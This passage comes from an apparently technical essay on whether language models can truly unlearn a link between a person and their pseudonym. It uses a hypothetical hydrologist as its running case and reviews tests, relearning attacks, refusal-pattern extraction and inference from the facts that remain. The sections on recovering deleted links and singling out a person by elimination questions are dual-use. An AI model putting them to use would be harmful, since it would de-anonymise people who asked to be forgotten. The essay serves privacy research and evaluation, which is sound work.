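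The researchers also gave the models four possible values and measured which one each model assigned the highest probability. After NPO, Llama 3.1 8B still ranked the right value first 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a model trained without data about these people. Guessing should give 25%, so a model that never learned the information is a better baseline than chance. In Mistral 7B, however, NPO reduced the figure to 40%.

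Yu and colleagues found that none of twenty published unlearning methods demonstrably removed the details from the weights. A method that scrambles the person's name before the model processes the question prevented leaks much better. But every question in K-Bench names the person, so the benchmark can't show whether that method would also work when a question uses a description or a pseudonym instead.

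Reading more outputs also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If each of n outputs has an independent probability p of containing the right answer by luck, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If six independent outputs each have a 5% chance of matching the right person by luck, the chance of at least one match is about 26%. A date of birth is hard to guess, but a yes-or-no answer or a name from a short list is easy. The tester should therefore check for chance matches by searching the same outputs for people whom the model has never linked to the pseudonym or writing style.

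### A test for a pseudonym link

None of these benchmarks tests a link between two names, but a researcher could combine parts of them to build a test that does. Invented people would make the results easiest to interpret, because the researcher could control everything the model reads about them. The researcher would write articles under one name and posts under another, then train a model on them together with many other documents. A second model, the control, would learn the same facts about each name but none of the statements or shared clues that connect them. In Tollvane's case, the researcher would replace the lost gauge with a different incident in the control's training text for one of the two names.

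The researcher would then ask the same questions of the original model, the unlearned model and the control. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents' memories, testing versions of a conversation with and without a request to forget. The comparison distinguishes a system that has forgotten a fact from one that never stored it. For a pseudonym, it would show whether the original model had made the link.

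The test would need at least the following parts:

| Part | Example | Result after a successful removal |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym to name | Which of these hydrologists is oxbow_ledger? | Tollvane is no more likely than in the control |
| Name to pseudonym | Which of these usernames belongs to Ruth Tollvane? | oxbow_ledger is no more likely than in the control |
| Matched pair | Are the author of this article and the writer of this post the same person? | "Yes" no more often than for unmatched pairs, after allowing for the control |
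| Unmatched pair | The same question, with an article by another hydrologist | About as many "yes" answers as in the control |
| Knowledge of the name | Where does Ruth Tollvane work? | As accurate as before |
| Knowledge of the pseudonym | What does oxbow_ledger complain about? | As accurate as before |

The first two parts should use several wordings and ways of referring to each side. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) pairs questions that differ only in how they identify the subject, and the same design would work here. For example, a tester could ask where oxbow_ledger works, where the person who posted about the eleven-month wait works, and where the author of a post quoted without its username works. Differences between the answers would show which ways of identifying the person still lead the model to Tollvane.

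For the pairs, the useful measure is the difference

D = P(yes | matched pair) − P(yes | unmatched pair).

Suppose the original model answers yes to 90% of matched pairs and 20% of unmatched ones, so D is 70 percentage points. After unlearning, it answers yes to 95% and 93%. The binding score used by Sun and colleagues would rise from 90% to 95%, which would suggest a stronger link, but D would fall to 2 points. For this test to work, the unmatched pairs have to be hard to tell from matched ones. If they combined Tollvane's articles with posts about baking, the model could reject them by subject alone. The articles should come from hydrologists with similar careers, and the posts from people who also complain about flood warnings.

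The two-trait questions from *ShadowBench* would add a test that mentions neither name. A researcher could describe the subject with a fact from the posts and offer facts from several hydrologists' articles as the options, or do the reverse. With 40 facts from the posts and 25 from the articles, this gives 2 × 40 × 25 = 2,000 questions. Another 40 × 39 + 25 × 24 = 2,160 questions would take both facts from the posts or both from the articles. A successful method would reduce accuracy on the first group to the control's level without changing accuracy on the second, whereas general damage to the model would lower both. The researcher should score questions about shared clues separately, because a model may still be able to match those by reasoning after it has lost the learned link.

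The researcher should score the model's knowledge of each name separately. If the model kept everything about Tollvane and lost everything about oxbow_ledger, the average would still be 50%, but the link would be gone only because the model had forgotten oxbow_ledger. Reporting the lower of the two scores would reveal this loss. The test should also cover nearby facts, such as those about other hydrologists and forum users. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) samples 30 facts from within three steps of the deleted fact in a knowledge graph, and the researcher could do the same around each name. Questions about well-known pen names, such as George Eliot, would show whether the method had damaged identity links in general.

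The number of people matters more than the number of questions, because a model's answers about one person are likely to rise and fall together. If a method succeeds for all n people in a test, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five people, the largest number that Sun and colleagues removed at once, this limit is 45%. For 100 people it is 3%.

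A developer could use part of this test for a real request without asking for Tollvane's name. The developer would ask the model, for each of 100 hydrologists, whether that person is oxbow_ledger, then send Tollvane all the answers so she could check the one about herself. But if the original model answered yes for only one hydrologist, the developer could probably work out who had made the request.

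## The difference between suppressing and erasing a link

A model could pass every part of such a test and still have the link between Ruth Tollvane and oxbow_ledger in its weights. The developer would then have suppressed the link. The model no longer states it, but someone could restore it with less effort than it would take to teach it to a model that never learned it. Erasing the link means that the weights no longer contain it. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction and add that changing the weights does not by itself prove that unlearning has succeeded.

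Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning method. The method has erased the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity is no help in predicting the other. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year were 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. After a successful erasure, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years the model had learned.

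The definition suits a link that a moderator stated in a single post, because the weights after erasure should look the same as if the moderator had named Colin Marrable instead. It suits an inferred link less well. If Marrable really were oxbow_ledger, the posts would describe other gauges in other words, and the weights would differ because of posts that Tollvane wants the model to keep. Deeb and Roger limit their definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess from other information, but the lost gauge makes Tollvane's name guessable.

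Nobody can calculate this quantity for a model with billions of weights. Researchers instead look at token probabilities, activations, and whether the information returns after further training.

### Token probabilities and activations

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, judge removal by how uncertain the model is. They measure uncertainty as entropy,

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the possible answers y,

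which should be about as high after unlearning as in a model that never saw the fact. Some methods instead hide the right answer among wrong ones, which they call obfuscation. The original association stays in the model, so a question that rules out the wrong answers can still bring it out.

They count name-swapping as obfuscation and tested it in Llama 3.1 8B on ten people, two at a time. After the swaps, the model answered 37% of five-option questions correctly on average, down from 74% before. Guessing would give 20%. Results varied widely between pairs, with accuracy falling from 100% to 18% for one and rising from 49% to 72% for another.

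The model also answered yes to every yes-or-no question about these people, whether the suggested fact was true or false. These answers don't reveal which facts are true, though Sun, Manakul and colleagues treat them as a failure of the method. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that some information survived.

Their own method trains the model to give all the options in a multiple-choice question the same probability. Accuracy fell to 19%, which is weak evidence of erasure because the test resembled the training. The model's refusal to answer 93% of open questions is more impressive, although the researchers had adjusted the training until it refused to write about the person. When they forced it to answer yes or no, it answered yes for 78% of the true facts and for between 58% and 66% of the false ones. With only 23 questions about true facts, that gap could be due to chance.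 They acknowledge there is no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning, since training on enough wrong answers would eventually flatten the model's predictions too.

Entropy can also fail to reveal an unusually low probability for Tollvane's name, which would identify her. If a model gives each of 100 hydrologists a 1% chance of being oxbow_ledger, the entropy is 4.61. If unlearning pushes Tollvane's probability to zero and the other 99 share the rest equally, the entropy falls only to 4.60. A tester should therefore also compare Tollvane's probability with her probability in a model that never learned the link.

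A probe is a simple classifier trained to extract a piece of information from a model's activations. Here it would take the activations for "oxbow_ledger" as input and predict which hydrologist the name belongs to. A correct prediction would be evidence of a remaining link only if a similar probe failed on the control model, because both names are associated with rivers and gauges anyway. An incorrect prediction would be weak evidence that the link had been erased. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, a method that disrupts the activations for unwanted material, even though carefully written prompts can still get the information out of those models.

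### Retraining on some of the deleted facts

Earlier researchers had tested unlearning by retraining models on the deleted facts and measuring how quickly the facts came back. The results were hard to interpret because the retraining itself taught the facts. Deeb and Roger avoided this by splitting the deleted facts into two groups, T and V. The developer unlearns both groups. The tester then trains the model on T and asks about V. The facts are independent, so learning those in T should not help the model work out those in V. If the answers in V return, they must still have been in the weights, and the training only reversed whatever had kept the model from giving them.

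They split each dataset into 628 facts for T and 157 for V. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and material relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, and calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining).

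For information from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had not noticeably damaged other knowledge. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy to 25% on questions the model should still answer, retraining brought back most of the deleted years.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays the model had learned through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was under 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. Since the questions had four options, guessing alone would give a rate of at least 25%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% accuracy at best after the same retraining, so the first two methods may have erased nearly everything the model had learned about them. This supports the suspicion that experiments with invented people make unlearning look more effective than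 it would be for Tollvane.

Even a low recovery rate doesn't guarantee erasure, because unlearning might suppress each fact separately. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model people's birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then trained it to suppress some birthdays and still give others by changing only the second half, which left the original information in place. Its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining. The test detected the suppression in that case, but they expect it could miss facts that are suppressed in different parts of a network.

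Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the recovery. They split activations into components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. Unlearning mainly changes a few dominant components that many facts share, and training on some of the facts changes these back for all of them. In their analysis, the share of the change in component k that n steps of retraining reverse is about

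1 − exp(−c σₖ² n),

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. Dominant components recover within a few steps, while minor ones take far longer.

Their method directs unlearning at the minor components. Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 57.6% on questions about cyberattacks. RMU reduced this to 28.7%, but retraining on other deleted facts raised it to 54.6%. The best combination using the new method reduced it to 25.9% with almost no loss of general knowledge, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. Most of the improvement depended on combining the method with an earlier technique that also filters out dominant components. When they added the new method alone to the same basic objective, retraining still raised accuracy to 52%.

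A badly damaged model can also seem resistant to retraining. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points and those treated with a variant of it regained 30, whereas models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. The test therefore has to include questions about unrelated knowledge to detect this damage.

Later training can restore deleted facts even if the new data contains none of them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned models tend to recover deleted content after fine-tuning on harmless data, and attributes this largely to similar sentence structure in the harmless data and the deleted content. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that minimal fine-tuning can restore the original behaviour. A developer could therefore bring back Tollvane's link by accident, perhaps by training the model on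 questions and answers about other forum users.

However, a returning fact is not always a sign of suppression. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies knowledge-graph embeddings, simpler models that represent entities and relations as lists of numbers. Even a model retrained from scratch without the deleted facts recovered some of them after an update that did not contain the deleted facts either. The useful comparison is therefore between the unlearned model and the retrained one after the same update.

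### Reteaching some links and testing others

A researcher could adapt the test by inventing 100 people, each with a name and a pseudonym. A model would learn all 100 links, preferably during its original training, and the researcher would try to remove them. The researcher would then reteach the model 80 of the links and ask it about the other 20.

The simplest version would use arbitrary links. One document would state each link, and nothing else would connect the two names. Learning that one hydrologist posts as mudlark_7 would then reveal nothing about who posts as oxbow_ledger. The researcher would give the same retraining to the original model and to a control that never learned the links, and calculate

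share recovered = (u − c) / (o − c),

where u, c and o are the accuracies of the unlearned, control and original models on the 20 links. Subtracting c allows for guessing and for any general skill that the retraining teaches. If the scores were 60%, 20% and 90%, the share recovered would be 57%. Deeb and Roger's formula, which has no such subtraction, would give 67%.

Links that the model has to infer are harder to test. Reteaching 80 of them might teach the model to look for shared clues, such as the lost gauge, and it could then infer some of the other 20 from those clues. A control model without the clues could not do this, so the score would mix recovered links with newly inferred ones. The researcher could estimate how much of the score comes from new inferences by also testing a model that learned the clues but none of the statements that connect the names.

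The researcher should ask for names from pseudonyms and pseudonyms from names, even if the retraining only goes from pseudonyms to names. The researcher should also try retraining on ordinary articles and posts that state no links, since this is closer to what a developer might do in the next update. With only twenty links tested, the true rate of return could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, even if none returned.

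The test would be harder to run on Tollvane's real link, because the developer would need other links to reteach. Invented links learned through fine-tuning would probably be too easy to erase, and the model could guess the people behind many famous pen names from other facts. Links from other people's removal requests would be the most realistic, but the developer would have to train a copy of the model on secrets those people had asked to have removed.

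### Weakening the activations for a person

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* presents a method called ERUF that tries to weaken a model's internal representation of a person as well as stop it from giving the person's name. It begins with prompts about 11 musicians, 5,824 in total, and records the MLP activations for each. After standardising them, it calculates a direction for one musician,

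d = mean(activations for that person) − mean(activations for other prompts).

Most of the other prompts are about the remaining musicians, so the direction should capture how the person differs from similar people. For Tollvane, the comparison group would be other hydrologists.

ERUF then adds a temporary component, called a capsule, to some of the layers. It splits the activations into a part along d and everything else, and reduces only the part along d. A gate controls the reduction:

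g = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(z − τ))),

where z measures how strongly the activations point along d, in standard deviations from the usual value. With the paper's settings of τ = 3 and k = 1.6, g is under 1% at z = 0, 50% at z = 3 and 96% at z = 5. Prompts unrelated to the person should therefore pass through almost unchanged.

Anyone with the model's files could remove the capsule, so ERUF next trains its effect into a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that modify the model's weights. Whenever the gate opens, ERUF saves the prompt, the answer with the capsule and the original answer. It then trains the model to prefer the capsule answer to the original, with further penalties on the original facts and the tokens of the person's name. Other terms in the loss limit changes to unrelated behaviour. The developer would still have to merge the adapter into the weights before releasing them, because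 a separate adapter is as easy to remove as the capsule.

The paper tests Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that use aliases, descriptions, partly hidden names and other languages. It counts a person as recovered if the answer contains their name, an alias or at least 15% of a list of associated keywords, or if the model assigns associated tokens a probability of at least 2%. Recovery fell from 63.89% to 20.15% of prompts, and answers containing a name or alias fell from 31.95% to 9.54%. When a prompt used only an alias, recovery fell from 89% to 22%. Recovery remained highest, at 34%, when prompts pressed the model to answer.

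The paper also sorts outcomes into three types. It counts how often answers mention the person and compares the probability of associated tokens early in the answer with their probability before unlearning.

| Type | Answers that name the person | Probability of associated tokens | Models after ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: attenuation | At most 5% | Lower than before | Llama 8B, Mistral 3B and 7B, Qwen 14B and 32B |
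| II: obfuscation | At most 5% | Higher than before | Llama 3B, Qwen 3B and 8B, DeepSeek 8B |
| III: instability | More than 5% | Higher or lower | DeepSeek 3B |

Qwen 8B named the person in only 3.3% of answers, but the probability of associated tokens was 11 times as high as before. In Qwen 14B, that probability fell to 3.5% of its original level. The paper suggests that unlearning becomes more stable as reasoning models get larger, but it does not test what causes the pattern. Size cannot be the only cause, because Mistral 3B had a Type I result and Llama 3B a Type II result. The settings may matter as much as size. When the researchers made the gate in Llama 8B stricter or looser, the probability rose to between 2 and 15 times its original level. The default settings may suit some of the smaller models badly. Alternatively, the penalty on a person's name may shift probability to other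 words associated with them, which are included in the token probability but not in the count of mentions.

A probability can also rise by a large ratio and remain tiny. In one of the gate experiments, a tenfold increase was a rise from about 0.001% to 0.013%. For Type I, any fall is enough, provided the model rarely names the person. The measure is a proxy, and the paper does not claim that ERUF deletes information irreversibly. None of its experiments checks whether retraining the model on some of the removed people brings back the others, a test that most other methods failed.

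The comparison with other methods is also uncertain, because the researchers ran those methods themselves. Recovery after three of the four was between 70% and 75%, higher than the untouched model's 64%, which suggests that they worked poorly in this setup. ERUF can also suppress related musicians whom the model was supposed to keep.

The larger problem for Tollvane is that ERUF, like Geometric Unlearning, targets a whole person. Comparing prompts that require the link with prompts about each name separately might give a direction for the link alone, but ERUF's experiments do not include such a direction.

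### Traces that could identify the pair

Unlearning can leave traces even when the deleted answer never appears. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise unlearned models from their outputs. The classifiers were over 90% accurate even when the prompts had nothing to do with the deleted material, and larger models were easier to recognise. Recognising an unlearned model reveals only that a developer has removed something, but Chen and colleagues also found that outputs can indicate whether particular material was in the forget set.

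*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Tollvane's problem. In one experiment, the researchers removed information about the relation between two entities, then searched for the pair using only the text of the model's answers. Among the 552 ordered pairs of 24 entities, their search found the right one in every run with at most 1,000 questions, because the model refused unusually often when asked about that pair. With NPO, the model's answers had no measurable overlap with the deleted ones, yet the researchers still reconstructed 96% of the deleted questions.

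They started with a list of candidates and a list of questions the model could still answer. Searching every username against every hydrologist would be a much larger task, but someone who already suspects oxbow_ledger is a hydrologist would have only one list of names to try.

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, found a more reassuring result for models that outsiders can question but not inspect. They used a test called FUMA to try to identify which of five questions a developer had made Llama 2 7B unlearn. They picked the right one 99% of the time with access to the weights, but only 22.5% of the time from the generated answers alone, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. One likely reason this differs from Au and colleagues' result is that these unlearned models gave plausible wrong answers, whereas the methods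 Au and colleagues studied produce recognisable refusals. If the unlearned fact is who is behind a pseudonym, though, a plausible wrong answer would implicate someone else.

Older versions of a model create a further risk. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes how to extract deleted data by comparing a model's probabilities before and after unlearning, even if the developer retrained the model from scratch without that data. If the weights are public, anyone who kept the earlier version still has a model that contains the link, and comparing it with the new version could help them find the link.

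### When suppression may be enough

Most of Tollvane's colleagues would use a language model through a company's website. They could not retrain it, inspect its activations or calculate gradients, so it might not matter to her whether the link was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety. The provider could also limit the number of questions and notice when someone asks about one hydrologist after another. Suppression may also do less damage than an attempt at erasure that removes facts about her work along with the link.

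The argument holds only if users have as little access as it assumes. Au and colleagues needed only text. Some providers let customers train their own versions of a model, as Treutlein and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, so users can sometimes retrain a model through a company's service. The company might also release the weights later or have them stolen. Deeb and Roger add that developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists clever prompts, because this is hard to assess. If the suppression relies on a filter that looks for both names, the company also has to keep a record of the pair for as long as it uses the filter.

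Xu and colleagues propose that a claim of removal should specify which kinds of access it covers and how long it holds. In Tollvane's case, the company might promise that users of its website cannot obtain the link through a stated range of questions, and that it will repeat the test after every update. If the reply about oxbow_ledger is also indistinguishable from the reply about any unknown account, suppression could give her most of the protection she wants. It would give her much less if the weights were public, because anyone could retrain the model and the company could not correct copies that others had already downloaded.

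## Reconstructing a removed link from the facts that remain

Even if a developer erased the link between Ruth Tollvane and oxbow_ledger, and later training did not bring it back, the model would still have 40 facts from the posts and 25 from the articles. Both sets would include the lost gauge, so a person or the model could work out the link again by comparing them.

This leads to an argument that nobody can remove such a link:

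- The link follows from facts that the model has under the two names.
- The model has to keep those facts.
- Erasing a link means that nobody can derive it from what the model keeps.
- Therefore, no method can erase the link.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is weaker than it looks. Shared facts usually make a link probable rather than certain. Tollvane might give up a few of the facts to protect the rest. Neither the retraining standard nor the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines require that nobody be able to derive the link.

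### How far a few clues narrow the field

Leave the gauge aside for a moment, and suppose oxbow_ledger is one of 100,000 people. Her posts reveal that she works in the water industry, like 1 in 200 of them, has a geography degree (1 in 50) and keeps chickens (1 in 20). The articles reveal the same things about Tollvane. If the three clues are independent, the expected number of other people who match all of them is

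99,999 × 1/200 × 1/50 × 1/20 ≈ 0.5.

The number of other matches will vary around this mean, m, roughly as a Poisson distribution. Someone who picks at random among all the people who match will then pick Tollvane with probability

(1 − e⁻ᵐ) / m,

which is 79% here. If the developer deletes the chickens from either set of facts, ten other people match on average, and the probability falls to 10%.

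Deleting a rare clue leaves more possible matches than deleting a common one. Without the water industry, about 100 other people match. The gauge is an even rarer clue. Perhaps 20 people ever worked on it, so it narrows the field almost as much as the job and the degree together. But common clues can also identify someone when combined. Eleven independent clues that each fit one person in three leave only 0.6 other matches on average, and 40 facts from a forum could easily include eleven like that. In that case, deleting the gauge alone would not protect Tollvane.

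Real clues are rarely independent. The general formula for the share of people who match is

P(water) × P(degree | water) × P(chickens | water and degree),

where each term after the first counts only people who match the clues before it. If 1 in 5 people in the water industry have a geography degree, rather than 1 in 50, five other people match all three clues instead of 0.5. The degree tells a reader less than its rarity suggests, and deleting it achieves less too. It raises the number of other matches from 5 to 25, whereas with independent clues it would raise it from 0.5 to 25. Correlation can also work against Tollvane. If only 1 in 100 people in the water industry keep chickens, the combination is unusual and the expected number of other matches drops to 0.1.

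Whether the clues lead anyone to the link also depends on who is reasoning from them. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, build this into their definition of unlearning. A method succeeds if

f(G, e) ≤ γ,

where e is the removed fact, G is the set of facts the model still has, f is a judge's score for how well e can be inferred from G, and γ is the highest score the tester will tolerate. The same model can pass with a weak judge and fail with a strong one.

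To test this, they took 200 facts that Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had each learned, all from a knowledge graph built from sources such as Wikipedia. They applied five unlearning methods to each model, collected the related facts that it still gave with some confidence, and had OpenAI's o4-mini rate from 0 to 5 how strongly these supported the removed fact. They measured effectiveness by the average fall in this rating as a share of its original value. In most settings, effectiveness was at least 20% lower when o4-mini was given the related facts than when it was given only the target fact. Some of these drops mean little because the method had hardly worked in the first place, as when a score went from 0.027 to 0.007. A better example is NPO on Llama, which scored 0.69 on the target alone and 0.585 with the related facts. The model's answers about nearby facts stayed the same 94% of the time.

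In one case, a model no longer gave a confident answer about whether B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to ownership of the building, so the judge inferred that the firm created it. This is a good guess rather than a deduction, since a property company can own buildings by many architects. Someone who inferred Tollvane from the gauge would be reasoning in much the same way. The judge could have recalled the building's architect from its own knowledge, but Wei and colleagues read its reasoning in 50 cases and found no sign of outside knowledge.

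The judge's ratings mostly agreed with those of three PhD students. Where they differed, the judge had often found routes that the students missed among 50 to 100 facts, or had missed an inference with several steps. Stronger models will presumably miss fewer of these inferences, and extra reasoning effort already helps current models name writers they know only slightly.

The effect of unlearning also depends on the kind of reasoning a question requires. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* covers six forms of reasoning, including questions that use an alias for the subject and questions that rule out every answer but one. NPO reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 72% on direct questions, 60% on alias questions and only 31% on elimination questions. Elimination would be a natural way to look for oxbow_ledger, since a user could ask about each hydrologist at Harrowmere in turn and see whom the model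 fails to rule out. The pattern was different with RMU, which reduced the same model's accuracy by 22% on direct questions and 82% on alias questions.

### How many facts have to go

Tollvane wants the model to keep what it has learned under each name, but she may not need it to keep every fact under both. For example, the model could still associate the lost gauge with her articles but no longer with oxbow_ledger. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many facts she would have to give up.

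Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, were the first to state this problem precisely for language models. Their example is a family in which Camila Flores is the mother of Wyatt Ross. If a model forgets this but still has the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can deduce the missing relationship (given the rule that a man's child is also his wife's). Let K be the facts a model has, and R a set of such rules. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that the rules produce when someone applies them over and over. A method that removes the facts U has "deeply unlearned" a target k if

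k is not in Ω(K without U, R).

A set of deleted facts is minimal if restoring any one of them would make the target deducible again. There are often several minimal sets, because deleting any fact in a chain of reasoning breaks that chain.

A rule for identity links might concern events that only one person can take part in:

(X, gave the closing talk at, C) and (Y, gave the closing talk at, C) → X is the same person as Y.

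If the model has learned that oxbow_ledger and Tollvane both closed the same conference, the developer has to remove the link and either the fact about oxbow_ledger or the fact about Tollvane. With three such shared facts, the developer has to remove the link and three facts out of 65, and can choose among 2³ = 8 minimal sets. If other facts imply one of the deleted ones, the developer has to remove those too. The model still loses little, and this undermines the premise that it has to keep everything.

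Current methods rarely delete so precisely. Wu and colleagues invented 100 related people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules, and trained four models on them. They then tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time, with gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods. For each attempt, they compared the facts the model had lost, U, with the minimal set U* that it came closest to covering:

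recall = (number of facts in both U and U*) / (number of facts in U*),

accuracy = the share of facts outside U* that the model kept.

No method reached 80% on both recall and the share of other facts kept in any of the four models. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts on average when recall was at least 80%, so the developer would lose more than a fifth of them to remove a single relationship. Some relationships are hard to remove because they require more than ten deletions.

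Even a recall of 80% is a lenient standard, because anything below 100% is a failure. By definition, a model that has lost only part of every minimal set still has all the facts needed to deduce the target. The scores may be slightly too low, though, because the researchers could not search all the minimal sets. The three more effective methods also did better on the larger models, and the largest had only 8 billion weights.

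The losses were greatest among facts that resembled the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. This would be a problem for Tollvane, since the facts she wants to keep concern the same two names as the link.

An earlier study found that well-connected facts are also harder to remove, even when they don't imply one another. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, trained models on invented contracts between companies and people. They measured a contract's connectivity by adding up the contracts that its two parties had signed and subtracting one. They then compared the removal of a contract that scored 14 with one that scored 8, using

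deviation = 100 × √(forget² + (1 − retain)²),

where "forget" and "retain" measure how much of the right answers the model still gives for each set. Zero is ideal. With gradient difference on Llama 2 7B, the deviation was 65.6 for the well-connected contract and 29.4 for the other. The well-connected one was harder to remove in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and method, although the gap was small for methods that train the model on preferred answers. Counted the same way, with each fact as a connection, the link between Tollvane's two names would score 41 + 26 − 1 = 66. That is far outside the range of the experiment, but it suggests that an identity link is an awkward thing to remove.

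The method in *GONE*, called NEDS, tries to protect a fact's neighbours. It combines NPO on the target fact with ordinary training on ten similar facts, which act as anchors. In the table, the first three score columns show how little of the right answer the model gave about removed facts, and the last shows how much it gave about retained ones. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Method | Direct questions | Reversed questions | Multi-step questions | Retained facts |
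|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | NEDS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | NPO | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | NEDS | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

NEDS was much better than NPO at blocking answers to indirect questions in Llama, but Mistral still answered more reversed questions after NEDS than after NPO. The scores for retained facts are hard to interpret. Three of the four are higher than before unlearning, probably because the training also changed how the models word their answers.

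The larger problem for Tollvane is how the benchmark chooses its retained facts. It searches the knowledge graph and excludes any fact within three steps of the removed one. If the target is an award, for instance, the benchmark may retain the winner's place of birth but not where the award ceremony took place. This measures collateral damage cleanly, but it leaves out the cases where forgetting a link conflicts with keeping the facts that imply it. The multi-step questions also test only whether the unlearned model reaches the answer, not whether a reader could work it out from the neighbouring facts that NEDS protects.

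*Making LLMs Truly Forget* addresses that conflict with a method called DUMIC. It first prompts the model for facts that connect the two ends of the target link and discards paths that don't support the link. It then looks for a minimum cut, which is the set of deletions with the lowest total weight that breaks every remaining path. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so DUMIC tends to break a path at the fact with the lowest confidence.

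The paper tests this on 100 facts about Harry Potter characters in each of two recent models. The table shows the results for NPO with retain training. The first score for each model measures how much unlearning weakened the paths to the target, and the second is the share of nearby questions the model still answered as before.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: paths weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers kept | Gemma 4 31B: paths weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers kept |
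|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

In Qwen, the minimum cut broke most of the paths and did little damage nearby. This is the most encouraging result so far for removing inferable facts, but the gain was smaller in Gemma, so success depends on the model. It also depends on finding the paths. A search that used only the model's answers found 828 valid paths in Gemma, and adding names decoded from the activations in its middle layers raised this to 1,376. A developer who only asked a model what connects oxbow_ledger to Tollvane would therefore probably miss some of the clues.

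The share of nearby answers kept excludes the supporting facts, so deliberately deleting them doesn't count as a loss. For Tollvane it would be one, because every supporting fact comes from something she wrote. She could decide how much each deletion matters, for example by keeping the gauge in her articles and giving it up in her posts. The paper doesn't test identity links, because it first merges aliases such as Lily Evans and Lily Potter into one entity.

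### A stricter demand than retraining

A model retrained without any statement that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans might still infer it. This would be a success by the retraining standard but a failure by the argument at the start of this section.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing data gives no guarantee about what a model will output. A developer can delete particular documents from a dataset and retrain the model, but this doesn't exclude the patterns that the model picks up across the remaining documents. Even if a developer removed every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, the retrained model might still produce images that resemble him.

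Requiring that nobody can derive the link is impractical without a limit, which γ provides in the definition by Wei and colleagues. If Tollvane accepts a 10% chance that someone picks her out, deleting the fact about the chickens is enough in the example with 100,000 people. The argument then shows that removing the link requires deleting other facts, not that removal is impossible. More facts must be deleted if the people who might try to identify her are more skilled or can look up more elsewhere.

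An output filter doesn't avoid this problem. A colleague could ask the model what oxbow_ledger has written about gauges and, in a separate conversation, what Tollvane has written about them. Neither answer mentions the link, so the filter has nothing to block, and the colleague can make the connection on their own. Bogen and colleagues argue more generally that no filter can anticipate everything people might do with a model's outputs.

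### Inferring a link across training documents

A model that makes the connection during training may not need such help from its user. *Connecting the Dots* considers a developer who censors a dangerous fact in the training data but leaves hints about it in many documents. In the experiment with City 50337 and four other unnamed places, the trained GPT-3.5 models named the right city 56% of the time when asked. They also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

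Other tasks in the paper show that models can pool very weak evidence. In one, each training example gave the result of a single coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were often wrong when asked for the probability, but those trained on the 80% coin leaned towards the higher answer. From this leaning alone, the researchers could identify the coin used to train 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. A model could similarly pool evidence of Tollvane's habits from many posts, even if no single post would make anyone think of her.

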